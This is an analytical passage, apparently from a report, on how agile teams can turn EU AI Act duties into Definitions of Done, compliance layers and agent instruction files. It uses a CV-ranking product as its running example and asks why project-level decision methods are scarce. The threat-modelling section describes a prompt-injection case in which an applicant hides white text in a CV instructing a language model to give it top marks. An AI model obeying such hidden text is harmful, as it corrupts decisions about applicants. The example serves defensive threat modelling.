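Only four of the twelve items go into the Definition of Done. The others depend on meetings or on documents that do not stop a release. The item on human review, for example, belongs to the sprint review, and a Scrum team may release its work before that meeting.

### What the practitioners thought

The 11 practitioners came from industries including car manufacturing, insurance, railways and public administration. After they filled in the survey, the researchers interviewed each of them for about half an hour in October and November 2025 and asked about unusually high or low ratings.

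Human review of outputs scored highest, with a median of 5 on all three questions. Schrader and colleagues explain that agile teams already recognise this practice. One participant said that existing reviews covered AI-generated code. The two items with a median feasibility of 3 would add work.

- Documenting AI's influence received the only "strongly disagree" in the survey, from a sales manager at an IT services company, and three other low ratings. The participants supported openness about AI but worried about the effort in teams with no established way to record it. Schrader and colleagues suggest short labels on user stories and code changes instead of long templates.
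- One participant objected that regulatory changes "require organizational coordination" and that a team can't regulate itself in a retrospective. Another thought the meeting was already too full.

The second objection is convincing. An eight-person team building recruitment software is unlikely to learn of an amendment to EU law, such as the Digital Omnibus, from a sprint retrospective. A lawyer or compliance officer should track changes in the law and tell the team when a condition needs updating.

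Participants also disagreed about which companies would find the guideline easiest to use. An agile coach at a very large car company thought the items suited large organisations and that small teams needed individual solutions. The head of a small consultancy expected small teams, being closer to the work, to take the items more seriously. Schrader and colleagues found that a team's existing habits mattered more than its industry. Teams that already used a Definition of Done expected few difficulties, while others would have to create one first. For companies with less agile experience, the researchers recommend starting with roles and risks.

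The ratings reflect participants' expectations, since none of them had worked with the guideline. The researchers recruited most participants through professional contacts. The participants were mainly coaches, managers and consultants, with one software developer and no data scientists. No legal expert formally checked whether the items reflect the Act correctly. Schrader and colleagues acknowledge this and advise teams to have their own lawyers review the wording.

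### Two kinds of sandbox and two kinds of AI work

A legal check would probably have raised questions about the sandbox items. For software developers, a sandbox is an isolated test environment they can set up in an afternoon. In the AI Act, it is a "controlled framework set up by a competent authority", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). A company tests its system there under official supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. Each member state must have at least one such sandbox operating by 2 August 2027.

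Schrader and colleagues know the legal meaning of "sandbox". They cite the correct article, call the sandboxes voluntary and describe experiments "under regulatory observation". But the item is an instruction to deploy AI systems in "sandbox environments" before productive use, with no mention of an authority. A developer would naturally take this to mean a test server. Under the legal meaning, the item would be impractical as a general rule, because a team can't admit itself to an official programme and the Act doesn't require it to join one.

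The practitioners may have had test servers in mind too, since they gave the item a median feasibility of 4 in late 2025, well before the deadline for the national sandboxes. A clearer guideline would have two items: "test every AI system in an isolated environment before release" and "ask the legal department whether to apply for a regulatory sandbox". The first is good engineering practice, but it doesn't give a team the legal guidance that a regulator could.

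Two participants pointed out another ambiguity, between developing AI and developing with AI. The recruitment team does the first when it trains the ranking model and the second when it uses a coding assistant to help write an ordinary web page. Articles 11 and 13 concern the first case and require the provider of a high-risk system to document it and explain it to deployers. The corresponding item asks the team to make AI's influence on its work products traceable. That sounds more like labeling code that an assistant wrote, which a team could do without having any technical documentation for its ranking model.

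The top-rated item has a similar problem. Article 14 concerns people's ability to oversee a system while it is in use. In the recruitment example, a recruiter must be able to understand the ranking well enough to disregard it. Developers who check a sample of rankings in every sprint review may find faults, but this does not give recruiters that ability.

### An entry for the CV ranking

The recruitment team could add the following invented entry to its Definition of Done. It applies to any change to the ranking model, its data or the screen where recruiters see the ranking.

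| Condition | How a colleague checks it | Related article |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison between groups has run on the new version, and the result is within the limit the company has approved. | the automated test and the updated model card | 10 |
| The software cannot reject an applicant by itself. | an automated test | 14 |
| A recruiter has looked at 20 ranked CVs, with the scores hidden at first, and has been able to change the order. | a note of each disagreement | 14 |
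| The risk register lists any new risk to applicants and names the person who will deal with it. | the register | 9 |

Stating when the entry applies limits the extra work. A developer who corrects a spelling mistake on the login page can ignore all four conditions, but one who retrains the model will need perhaps an hour of a recruiter's time.

If an employer again asks for automatic rejection and a developer builds it, the change fails the second condition and the team can't release it. The product owner can still ask to remove the condition, but everyone on the team will know.

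Before the team can apply the first condition, someone above it has to choose the fairness metric and the limit, because the Definition of Done can only enforce that choice. The company also needs a legal basis for using data on which groups applicants belong to. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for certain processing that detects bias, but the company's lawyers would have to confirm that the test qualifies.

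The Definition of Done entry covers only the parts of a few legal duties that come up in a sprint. It doesn't make the applicant ranking lawful by itself, because the company still needs complete documentation and a quality management system. It also doesn't address whether ranking applicants is a good idea, since a team applies its Definition of Done to work that somebody has already ordered.

### Volkswagen's Level of Done

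Volkswagen developed a way to produce such conditions for many teams. Poth, Kottke and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Lean integration of IT security and data privacy governance aspects*. Specialists turn each law or standard into a "layer", a table of tasks that a team must complete. Each team selects the layers that apply to its product, merges them into one table and adds measures against risks specific to the product. The result is the team's Level of Done.

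The table's columns, called levels, follow the points at which one group hands work to another. The layer for security standards has three levels: customers and other stakeholders agree on the requirements, developers build the software, and an authorised person approves the release. The GDPR layer has only the first two. Its development tasks include making consent as easy to withdraw as to give and deleting a person's data on request.

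Merging these two layers was simple because no task in one had to wait for a task in the other. In general, if the larger layer has L levels and the smaller one has t tasks, the merged table has between L and 2t + L levels. With three levels and ten tasks, the range is 3 to 23. Poth and colleagues consider the upper end theoretical, but the formula shows why they try to minimize handovers, because an agile team has to wait at each one. Merging the layers reveals conflicts between laws but doesn't resolve them.

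The specialists are accountable for keeping a layer complete and up to date, and the team is accountable for carrying it out and providing evidence. Within a Scrum team, Poth and colleagues assign accountability to the Scrum master, who helps the team work effectively. The practitioners Schrader and colleagues interviewed opposed leaving compliance to the Scrum master or any other single person. The two positions are partly compatible because Poth and colleagues let everyone on the team take on tasks, but only the Volkswagen scheme makes clear whom an auditor should contact.

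Volkswagen tried the layers in selected teams at three of its companies, including Audi. Some teams kept using their old compliance procedures as a precaution, so the trial couldn't show that the layers were enough on their own. Poth and colleagues call the evaluation limited, and they did not test a product with many layers or conflicting ones.

Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, later produced a layer for the AI Act. Data scientists, quality managers and legal experts worked from a November 2022 draft of the law and began to evaluate the layer in ongoing machine-learning projects. Schrader and colleagues consider it the most direct earlier attempt to put the Act's duties into an agile document, but note that it is specific to car software and has not been validated with practitioners outside the company. A team reusing it would also have to compare it with the Act's final text and the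 2026 amendment.

A layer's first level could be as useful to the recruitment company as the developers' tasks. The GDPR layer puts some matters at that level because the business is ultimately accountable for data protection. An AI Act layer could put the intended use of the ranking there too, so that managers would have to state, before the developers begin, which employers may use it.

### Nokia's 22 guidelines

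*RAI Guidelines*, by Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs (2023), assigns each of 22 guidelines to designers, engineers or managers, and to the development, deployment or use stage. The researchers extracted 16 of the guidelines from 17 research papers. Two experts on technical standards compared these with eight international standards for AI and added the other six. The researchers then matched each guideline with articles in a draft of the AI Act.

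Several guidelines apply to the whole project. Under the first two, all three professions should identify the intended uses with the relevant parties and get those uses approved by an ethics committee or a similar body. Another covers how to shut a system down safely. Most of the other guidelines deal with the data, the model and its documentation.

An interactive website shows each guideline as a card. The user answers whether they have already followed the guideline and, if not, whether the project should follow it in future. If both answers are no, the card goes to a pile of inapplicable guidelines. At the end, the user can download a report of all the answers, which a team could attach to its risk register. An engineer must go through 20 cards for development alone, so the tool suits the start of a phase better than every sprint.

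Fourteen AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers from one large technology company applied the website and, for comparison, a web page with the items from Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist to their own projects, for up to 20 minutes each. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the guidelines scored 66 on average and the checklist 44. Twelve of the 14 found the guidelines valuable for learning about responsible AI, and ten thought they matched current regulation.

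The comparison gave Nokia's guidelines an advantage because they came with navigation, examples and a summary, while the checklist was an ordinary page. The result is therefore weak evidence of which set of questions is better. Participants also judged the match with regulation from excerpts of the law and summaries of the standards. The Act's articles have been renumbered since the draft, which had 85. Monitoring after release, for example, moved from Article 61 to Article 72, so a team that copied the published list of articles would often look up the wrong duty.

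| | Schrader and colleagues | Level of Done | Nokia's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the duties | researchers | the company's own specialists | researchers and experts on standards |
| Where they end up | team meetings and documents | one table of tasks per product | a downloadable report |
| Who checks | the team | the team, with audits from outside | nobody in particular |
| Version of the AI Act | final text, old dates | draft of November 2022 (Cariad's layer) | an earlier draft |
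| Evidence | opinions of 11 practitioners | trials in selected teams | 14 employees, up to 20 minutes each |

Volkswagen's approach divides responsibility in the most detail, and the guideline by Schrader and colleagues is the easiest for a single team to adopt. None of the studies compared products built with and without the rules.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A Definition of Done is written for people, but AI agents now write some of the code it covers. Developers give these agents standing instructions in a text file, often called AGENTS.md, stored with the program's code. By May 2026, more than 60,000 open-source projects used this format. An earlier analysis of 2,303 instruction files found mostly technical content, such as how to build the program, and few instructions about security.

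Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, looked for ethical values in such files. They searched GitHub and used ChatGPT's web search to find files that might contain ethical guidance, then inspected 25 projects by hand and chose six as examples. Because they looked for files with ethical content, the study shows that such instructions exist but not how common they are.

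Some of the six examples would be much easier for an agent to act on than others. One file has instructions to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", keep a human in the loop and be transparent. Treude and colleagues doubt that an agent could derive any particular behaviour from this. Another lists names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, with an instruction to check whether people with the same qualifications get different outcomes. The recruitment team could use this instruction almost unchanged. Other files have instructions to make designs accessible, reduce energy use, or use language that non-native speakers of English can follow.

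One file includes an instruction for the agent to avoid "moral lectures or unsolicited opinions". This is a reasonable request about tone, but it could lead the agent to leave out a warning the team would have wanted, for example if a developer at the recruitment company asked it to add automatic rejection.

Treude and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the instructions, but they propose experiments that compare an agent's behaviour with and without the file. A study they cite found that instruction files can reduce an agent's running time without reducing the number of tasks it completes, but this finding concerns efficiency, not ethics.

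Until such experiments exist, teams should treat an instruction file as a request that the agent may not follow. The recruitment team could write "never use the postcode as an input to the ranking" in the file and add a test that fails when the model receives a postcode. The instruction may prevent the agent from writing code that the team will reject, and the test works whether or not the agent has followed the instruction. Permission settings can also help, for example by preventing an agent from releasing software without a person's approval.

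### Bypassed policies and the limits of compliance

Writing rules down does not ensure that people follow them. Neumann and colleagues (2026) studied how agile teams in three German organisations used generative AI. One of the organisations sorted its AI tools by the risk levels of the AI Act. According to Schrader and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, regulatory pressure led to internal policies, which practitioners then bypassed to keep up their speed. They present their guideline as a response to this finding.

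They reply that people resist extra procedures more than the rules themselves. Eight of the 11 practitioners emphasised that a company should build the items into existing work. One said the items were realistic only if they "become part of daily work and are not perceived as an additional burden". Participants also reported that teams dropped separate compliance meetings first when a deadline approached.

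Teams may plausibly bypass a Definition of Done less often than a separate policy, but nobody has tested this. A team in a hurry can tick a box without doing the check, or call a new feature a "prototype" so that the conditions seem not to apply. Constantinides and colleagues add that professionals may avoid using guidelines if they fear being held responsible for the answers. Automated tests help with conditions that a program can check. For the others, Volkswagen's approach includes specialist audits and allows product teams to check one another. Training matters too, because a recruiter who doesn't understand what the model can get wrong may approve 20 CVs without noticing any errors.

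Even a team that follows every legal rule may neglect ethical problems. Westerstrand (2025), in an article on fairness in AI development, argues that complying with the AI Act does not fulfil all of a developer's ethical obligations, and makes recommendations for agile teams. The recruitment company, for example, could document its model, control its data and let recruiters overrule the ranking without asking applicants what they think of the ranking or considering whether a simple filter would be enough.

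Defenders of legal conditions can reply that a legal minimum still helps, especially in companies that would otherwise do nothing. The Finnish managers whom Agbese and colleagues interviewed treated ethical requirements as legal duties. A developer who tells such a manager that the law will require human oversight from December 2027 has a stronger argument than one who cites a principle in a guideline.

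A team can also use the format for rules that no law requires, such as its decision about postcodes or a requirement it has derived with IEEE 7000, and list them next to the duties from the AI Act. But these voluntary rules are the easiest to remove, because deleting them breaks no law. At Volkswagen, a team that changes a Level of Done for its product has to validate the change with the specialists who provide that Level of Done and add at least one compensating check. A company could protect its own ethical rules in the same way.

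## Why project-level decisions have few dedicated methods

The methods available to agile teams make it much easier to set conditions on an AI product than to decide whether it should exist. In their 2021 paper on ECCOLA, Vakkuri and colleagues wrote that they were "not currently aware of any method" for higher-level design and development decisions about AI systems. This section first checks whether they were right, then looks for reasons.

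### The 2021 claim and what existed then

The same research group had made a stronger claim a year earlier. *This is Just a Prototype* and *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (both Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) stated that no project-level methods existed for AI ethics. Both papers cite the 2019 review by Morley and colleagues, which did not count how many tools supported a particular decision. The review was therefore weak evidence that such methods did not exist, and the 2021 wording is fairer.

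The 2021 paper defines methods as ways of acting that direct how people work. Several things that existed by the end of that year could meet this definition.

| What existed | Specific to AI? | Help with project-level decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design (1990s) | no | studies of everyone the system will affect | little practical guidance |
| RESOLVEDD (1993) | no | nine steps for one ethical decision | no link to development work |
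| 16 impact assessments in Ayling and Chapman's review | yes | questions about likely effects | only five include public or stakeholder participation |
| *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) | no | cards and a board for assessing impacts | no set way to return to the questions in later sprints |
| Deliberation proposed by Gogoll and colleagues (2020) | no | ethical discussion during development | still a proposal |
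| IEEE 7000 (2021) | no | a ranking of values before requirements | high cost |

Vakkuri and colleagues discussed the first two in the same paper and mentioned a 2019 ethical framework by Leikas and colleagues for designing autonomous systems. They discounted existing guidelines for higher-level decisions because companies did not seem to have adopted them. By that standard, ECCOLA would hardly have counted either, with eleven users in three companies.

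The impact assessments are the strongest counterexamples to the claim, because their makers designed them for AI and meant organisations to use them before or during a project. The claim holds only in the narrow sense that in 2021 there was probably no well-known procedure that was made for AI, fitted into a development team's normal work and ended in a decision about the whole project.

### What has appeared since

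Several newer methods come closer, including the agile versions of value-based engineering and Nokia's guidelines on intended uses. Deng and colleagues describe two more. In 2024, Bogucka and colleagues designed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists, who praised it for being practical and matching the EU AI Act. That year, Wang and colleagues worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, a tool that helps people identify possible harms while building early prototypes with a language model.

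*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype for outside assessors that directly addresses the decision to build. It includes interview questions for an organisation's leaders about the benefits and risks they considered, the alternatives without AI, the stakeholders they consulted and how they took those stakeholders' views into account. In one example, the assessor asks why the organisation began work on an AI system for homelessness and whether it decided that the system would bring a net benefit. The recruitment company's managers would struggle to answer some of these questions, because they promised the CV ranking before anyone had spoken to an applicant.

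The gap is smaller than it was in 2021, but few methods specify who can stop a project and on what grounds, and there is still little evidence that any method has changed such a decision. In 2026, Chappidi and Singh found that researchers had rarely studied why organisations decide not to build an AI system. Of the two main empirical studies they discuss, one covers only public agencies in the United States. The other analyses 40 public cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm, mostly after deploying it.

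### Measurement and research

One explanation is that developers can measure a model's errors but have no accepted measure of whether a project should have gone ahead. A program can compare two groups' selection rates in seconds, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. If the recruitment company dropped the ranking after talking to applicants, nobody could count the people it had spared from a bad decision. It is therefore hard to prove that a project-level method works.

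This helps explain why there is so little evidence for these methods, but it does not fully explain why so few exist. Companies routinely use set procedures for decisions whose results they cannot measure in advance, such as which products to fund.

A related explanation is that research favours algorithms and short studies. A researcher can test a new way of reducing bias on a public data set within days. To test a project-level method, the researcher needs a company that will let outsiders watch a sensitive decision, and may then have to wait a year or more for the result. Getting companies to take part can be difficult even for a survey. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, built a free online guide covering every stage from development to monitoring and sent a survey about it to 40 companies working on autonomous driving. They received nine responses,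 two of them incomplete. The respondents found the guide relatable, but many considered its language too general and asked for precise instructions and examples.

The review by Deng and colleagues gives this explanation some support. More than 100 of its 161 studies report that existing aids are too abstract for real development work, but only 19 propose a new one for a particular application, industry or stage. The review left out papers that propose a tool without studying practitioners, so this contrast overstates the shortage of new aids. It found two studies of how companies work from 2019 and 49 from 2024, so a lack of interest in organisations can't be the whole problem. Deng and colleagues want researchers to spend less time listing familiar obstacles and more time testing remedies in companies over long periods.

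Universities and journals plausibly reward quick technical results, but none of these sources measured this, and nobody has shown how much it contributed to the lack of dedicated methods for project-level decisions.

### "This is just a prototype"

Another explanation is that nobody on a team is responsible for the ethics of the project. Evidence for this comes from the start-up study by Vakkuri and colleagues, who interviewed eight people working on three healthcare projects in Finland.

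| Project | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| A statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation | a data analyst, a consultant and a project coordinator |
| A tool that analyses speech to help with diagnosis | two developers and a project manager |
| A tool for finding one's way inside buildings | two developers |

The researchers called the projects "startup-like" because the projects had little time and money, commonly used agile methods and were building prototypes. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected people there to pay more attention to ethics than people in other fields.

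None of the three teams had discussed how its system might affect the people involved, though the interviewees could think of various harms when the researchers asked. The data analyst said that the marginalisation tool could affect how a region distributes funds or lead a school to take useless action, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". Several interviewees said they had not considered ethics because they were making a prototype. But customers were already testing the prototypes, and early versions tend to shape the final product.

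Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers care about ethics but lack the methods to act on their concerns. The interviews support the first claim better than the second. A few questions from an outside interviewer were enough to make the interviewees think of harms, so a team could do the same without an elaborate method. Acting on those harms would have depended on time, money and authority. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), an earlier paper on three healthcare companies, attributes the lack of action to business reasons, because ethics was not a formal requirement in the projects.

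Both papers come from the group that developed ECCOLA, and that group had an interest in finding a need for methods. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) comes from the same group. It covers five companies, all Finnish or Finnish branches of international companies, and none of them used any tool or method for AI ethics.

### The survey of 211 companies

The group's survey covers more companies in less depth. Vakkuri and colleagues collected answers from 249 people at 211 software companies, including 111 in Finland and 53 in the United States. Of these companies, 106 developed AI.

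| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Liability | 39% skipped the question or did not know |
| Misuse | 51% thought nobody could misuse their system |
| Unexpected behaviour | 34% had had problems with it |
| Plan for irregularities | 48% had one |
| Tracing decisions to individuals | 43% said they could |

About half of those who answered felt personally responsible for any harm their software caused. But 36% of respondents to another question thought that a company had done enough once it met the mandatory standards, and that users were then responsible for their own safety. The researchers suspected that some answers were too favourable, because the written comments did not always match them.

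Companies that developed AI gave much the same answers as those that did not. Vakkuri and colleagues infer that companies treated AI as just another feature. But the survey had no question about who decides whether to build a system, so it shows uncertainty about responsibility in general and provides little evidence about project-level methods.

Both studies are from 2020. Deng and colleagues found that many companies have since created specialist roles and review committees, and that some teams now look for possible bias while formulating the problem. But they also found that these specialists are often too few and have little job security. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries, found that familiarity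 with ethical principles and ways of reducing risk still varied by role and region.

Somebody usually owns the decision to build. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how social workers could influence technology, describes product managers as responsible for choosing which user problem a team addresses next and the order in which it builds features. Work that engineers judge too costly often disappears from the plan without anyone else formally deciding against it. At a company with many customers, one customer's request may never reach the schedule. If a single employer asked the recruitment company to notify applicants about the ranking, the request could disappear this way without anyone refusing it. Although the product manager is responsible for the plan, nobody has to answer for its effect on applicants.

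### Paying customers and affected people

Companies have little commercial reason to look for a method that might lead them not to build something. The Finnish managers whom Agbese and colleagues interviewed did not fund ethical requirements because customers did not ask for them. Small companies are also less able to act without such demand. Impink (2024) notes in *AI Startups and Ethics* that start-ups lack the spare resources to drop data or turn down business for ethical reasons.

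In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) looked at how this affects who takes part in development. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

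The practitioners' reasons for involving others were mostly commercial. Fifty-eight percent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use, but only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Thirty-two percent said their system affected people who did not use it, while 11% had involved such people. Twenty-eight percent said their system affected the general public, while 4% had involved members of the public.

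Participation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, done after the team had settled the system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out that purpose with users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own management or the customer's had set it. Three had at least used outside opinions to check whether the purpose made sense.

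One interviewee identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management, which cared only about the company's reputation. The interviewee also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from stakeholders.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public at all, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The sample was also unrepresentative, since most respondents came from a paid online panel and participants were mainly men in the UK. The researchers think that people who answered a survey about participation were probably more interested in it than most, in which case practitioners in general would involve others even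 less.

Demand is also low because the people affected are absent. Applicants might want a method that lets them object to a CV ranking before a company builds it, but they do not buy the software and often do not know that anyone is planning it. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. If employers refused to buy a ranking unless applicants had been consulted, the recruitment company would probably find a suitable procedure quickly.

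### Do sprints make the problem worse?

Agile development seems a plausible reason why project-level decisions have few dedicated methods, because a team tries to finish something useful in every sprint, and a decision not to build produces nothing to show at the review. Calling the work a "prototype" also makes it easy to postpone difficult questions. In the survey by Hladikova and colleagues, practitioners reported that ethics came up more often in the later phases of a project.

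But the studies cannot separate the effect of agile methods from that of deadlines and tight budgets, and none compares agile teams with teams that plan everything in advance. The managers in the study by Kallina and colleagues would presumably have set a system's purpose for their teams under either approach. One consultant quoted in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of people who promote ethics in technology companies, blamed investors instead. The consultant thought that a company with enough venture capital will build a product whether or not anyone needs it.

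Short cycles can even make it easier to stop a project. The recruitment team could spend one sprint on a simple filter, show it to recruiters and applicants, and learn whether anyone still wants a ranking. A company that had spent a year planning the ranking would find it harder to give up.

Companies do stop AI projects, often for reasons unrelated to ethics. Chappidi and Singh identified six kinds of reasons from academic papers, journalism and industry reports: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development difficulties, organisational changes, lack of resources, and legal concerns. A team may be unable to measure what it wants to predict, for example, or lose the support of a senior manager. Cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners confirmed that many of the reasons were not ethical concerns. A company that already checks whether it has the data and money for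 a project could discuss the effects on applicants at the same meeting, which would be easier than setting up a separate ethics process.

### How security got its methods

Security was once in a similar position. Nobody can fully measure how secure a program is, because developers cannot count the flaws they have missed. Security work also delays releases and adds nothing that most users notice. Yet it now has established methods that cover a whole project.

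In threat modelling, a team draws a diagram of how data move through its system and marks each point where data arrive from a source the team does not fully trust. It then goes through a list of possible attacks at each point, decides what to do about them and records the decisions. One common list, STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, has six types of threat: impersonating someone, tampering with data, denying one's actions, leaking information, making a service unavailable, and gaining unauthorised rights. If the recruitment team used a language model to read CVs, the team might notice under "tampering" that an applicant could hide white text in a CV instructing the model to give it top marks.

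Microsoft's customers gave the company a strong reason to use such methods. In 2001 the computer worms Code Red and Nimda spread through its server software and caused costly disruption. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company paused work on Windows for weeks to train developers and search for flaws. From 2004 it required its main products to follow the Security Development Lifecycle, which sets security tasks for every phase and a final review before release. General legislation on product security came much later, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of digital products.

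This history suggests that neither poor measurement nor pressure to release is enough to prevent project-level methods from emerging. Demand and ownership seem to matter more. The worms harmed paying customers, who knew whose software had failed, and a chief decision-maker made security everyone's job.

AI ethics has had its own scandals, but the harm often falls on people with less influence over the company. For example, Amazon built a recruitment model that learned from past hiring data to prefer men, a case the 211-company survey article also uses. The women it ranked lower were dealing with Amazon as applicants rather than customers, and most could not have known why they had failed. According to Deng and colleagues, the AI industry also lacks the structured incident reviews that safety-critical industries use to learn from failures.

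Security is an easier case in two other ways. Almost everyone agrees that an attacker should not succeed, whereas recruiters and applicants may reasonably disagree about whether software should rank CVs. Threat modelling also normally starts after somebody has decided to build the system. Based on this comparison, it seems companies could develop good routines for human oversight or complaints, but are less likely to develop one that leads them to abandon a profitable product.

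### Could regulation create the demand?

In the 2020 start-up study, Vakkuri and colleagues predicted that regulation would make companies want project-level methods and create some of their own. This prediction has partly come true. Volkswagen's software company developed a set of tasks for the EU AI Act, and Bogucka's impact assessment template and the guideline by Schrader and colleagues are also responses to that law.

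Privacy offers another reason to expect an effect. The review by Deng and colleagues includes four surveys that compared how practitioners rank ethical concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers connect with existing privacy laws. They add that companies often hire specialists and write policies before a new law takes effect. In the study by Kallina and colleagues, only 28% of practitioners gave legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did considered them one of their most important reasons.

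Companies may create procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing any decisions. Deng and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose research showed that US employers responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence of good conduct even where the employers' practices had hardly changed. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later described the same pattern in privacy. Teams that already bypass internal AI policies to save time would have a motive to do the minimum.

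The content of a law also matters, because methods written to meet it will concentrate on the duties it sets. Under the AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems concern how a company builds and documents a system. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory impact assessment at the very start of a project, in which the company would report how it had chosen the system's purpose together with the people affected. The recruitment company would then have had to talk to applicants before it promised employers the ranking. The proposal leaves open the hardest questions, which are who would represent applicants and what would happen if they objected.

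### The case against dedicated methods

Some people doubt that AI projects need special methods for these decisions. They can point to the survey of 211 companies, which cites an estimate that 90% of the work in an AI project is the same as in any other software project. Companies could use a general method such as value sensitive design or IEEE 7000 and add a few questions about AI. An applicant has much the same complaint whether a crude keyword filter or a neural network rejects them, and a general method would avoid debates about whether a simple scoring formula counts as AI.

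The argument is persuasive for methods as written, but less so in practice. User-centred design and agile development already encourage teams to involve other people, yet Kallina and colleagues found that companies mostly involve those who matter to revenue. A general method would have to require teams to involve a wider group, and someone would have to use it before the company settled on a product.

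CV ranking will remain legal under the AI Act if a company fulfils its duties, so the company still has to decide whether to offer it. Some people would leave such decisions to the law, because legislators have more legitimacy than a software company to decide which uses of AI a society should accept, and because a ban binds every competitor equally.

A third option is to rely on ethics specialists. Vakkuri and colleagues advise against leaving ethics to a high-level committee or one appointed person. They compare ethics to software quality, which a company cannot outsource either. This is their opinion rather than a result of the survey, and there is a case for using specialists. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, several participants described an ethical problem whose solution was to leave AI out of the feature, which they had recognised without needing a special procedure.

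Recognising an ethical problem with a project helps only if someone with authority listens. Hadley and colleagues (2024), whose work Deng and colleagues discuss, propose "algorithm review boards" modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Such boards are still rare, and many lack clear authority or a connection to daily development. The recruitment company could hire an excellent ethicist and still build the ranking if the ethicist first heard about it at a sprint review.

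The most useful additions a dedicated method could make may therefore be a fixed decision point before the company makes promises to customers and a named person who can refuse the project. The company could borrow nearly everything else from existing methods. At that decision point, it should also consider what it would lose by not building the system, since abandoning a project is not always the more ethical choice. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications, one afternoon and no software may read the last 300 badly. Chappidi and Singh cite research in which members of the public disliked using technology for its own sake but also feared losing the benefits of AI tools that nobody built.
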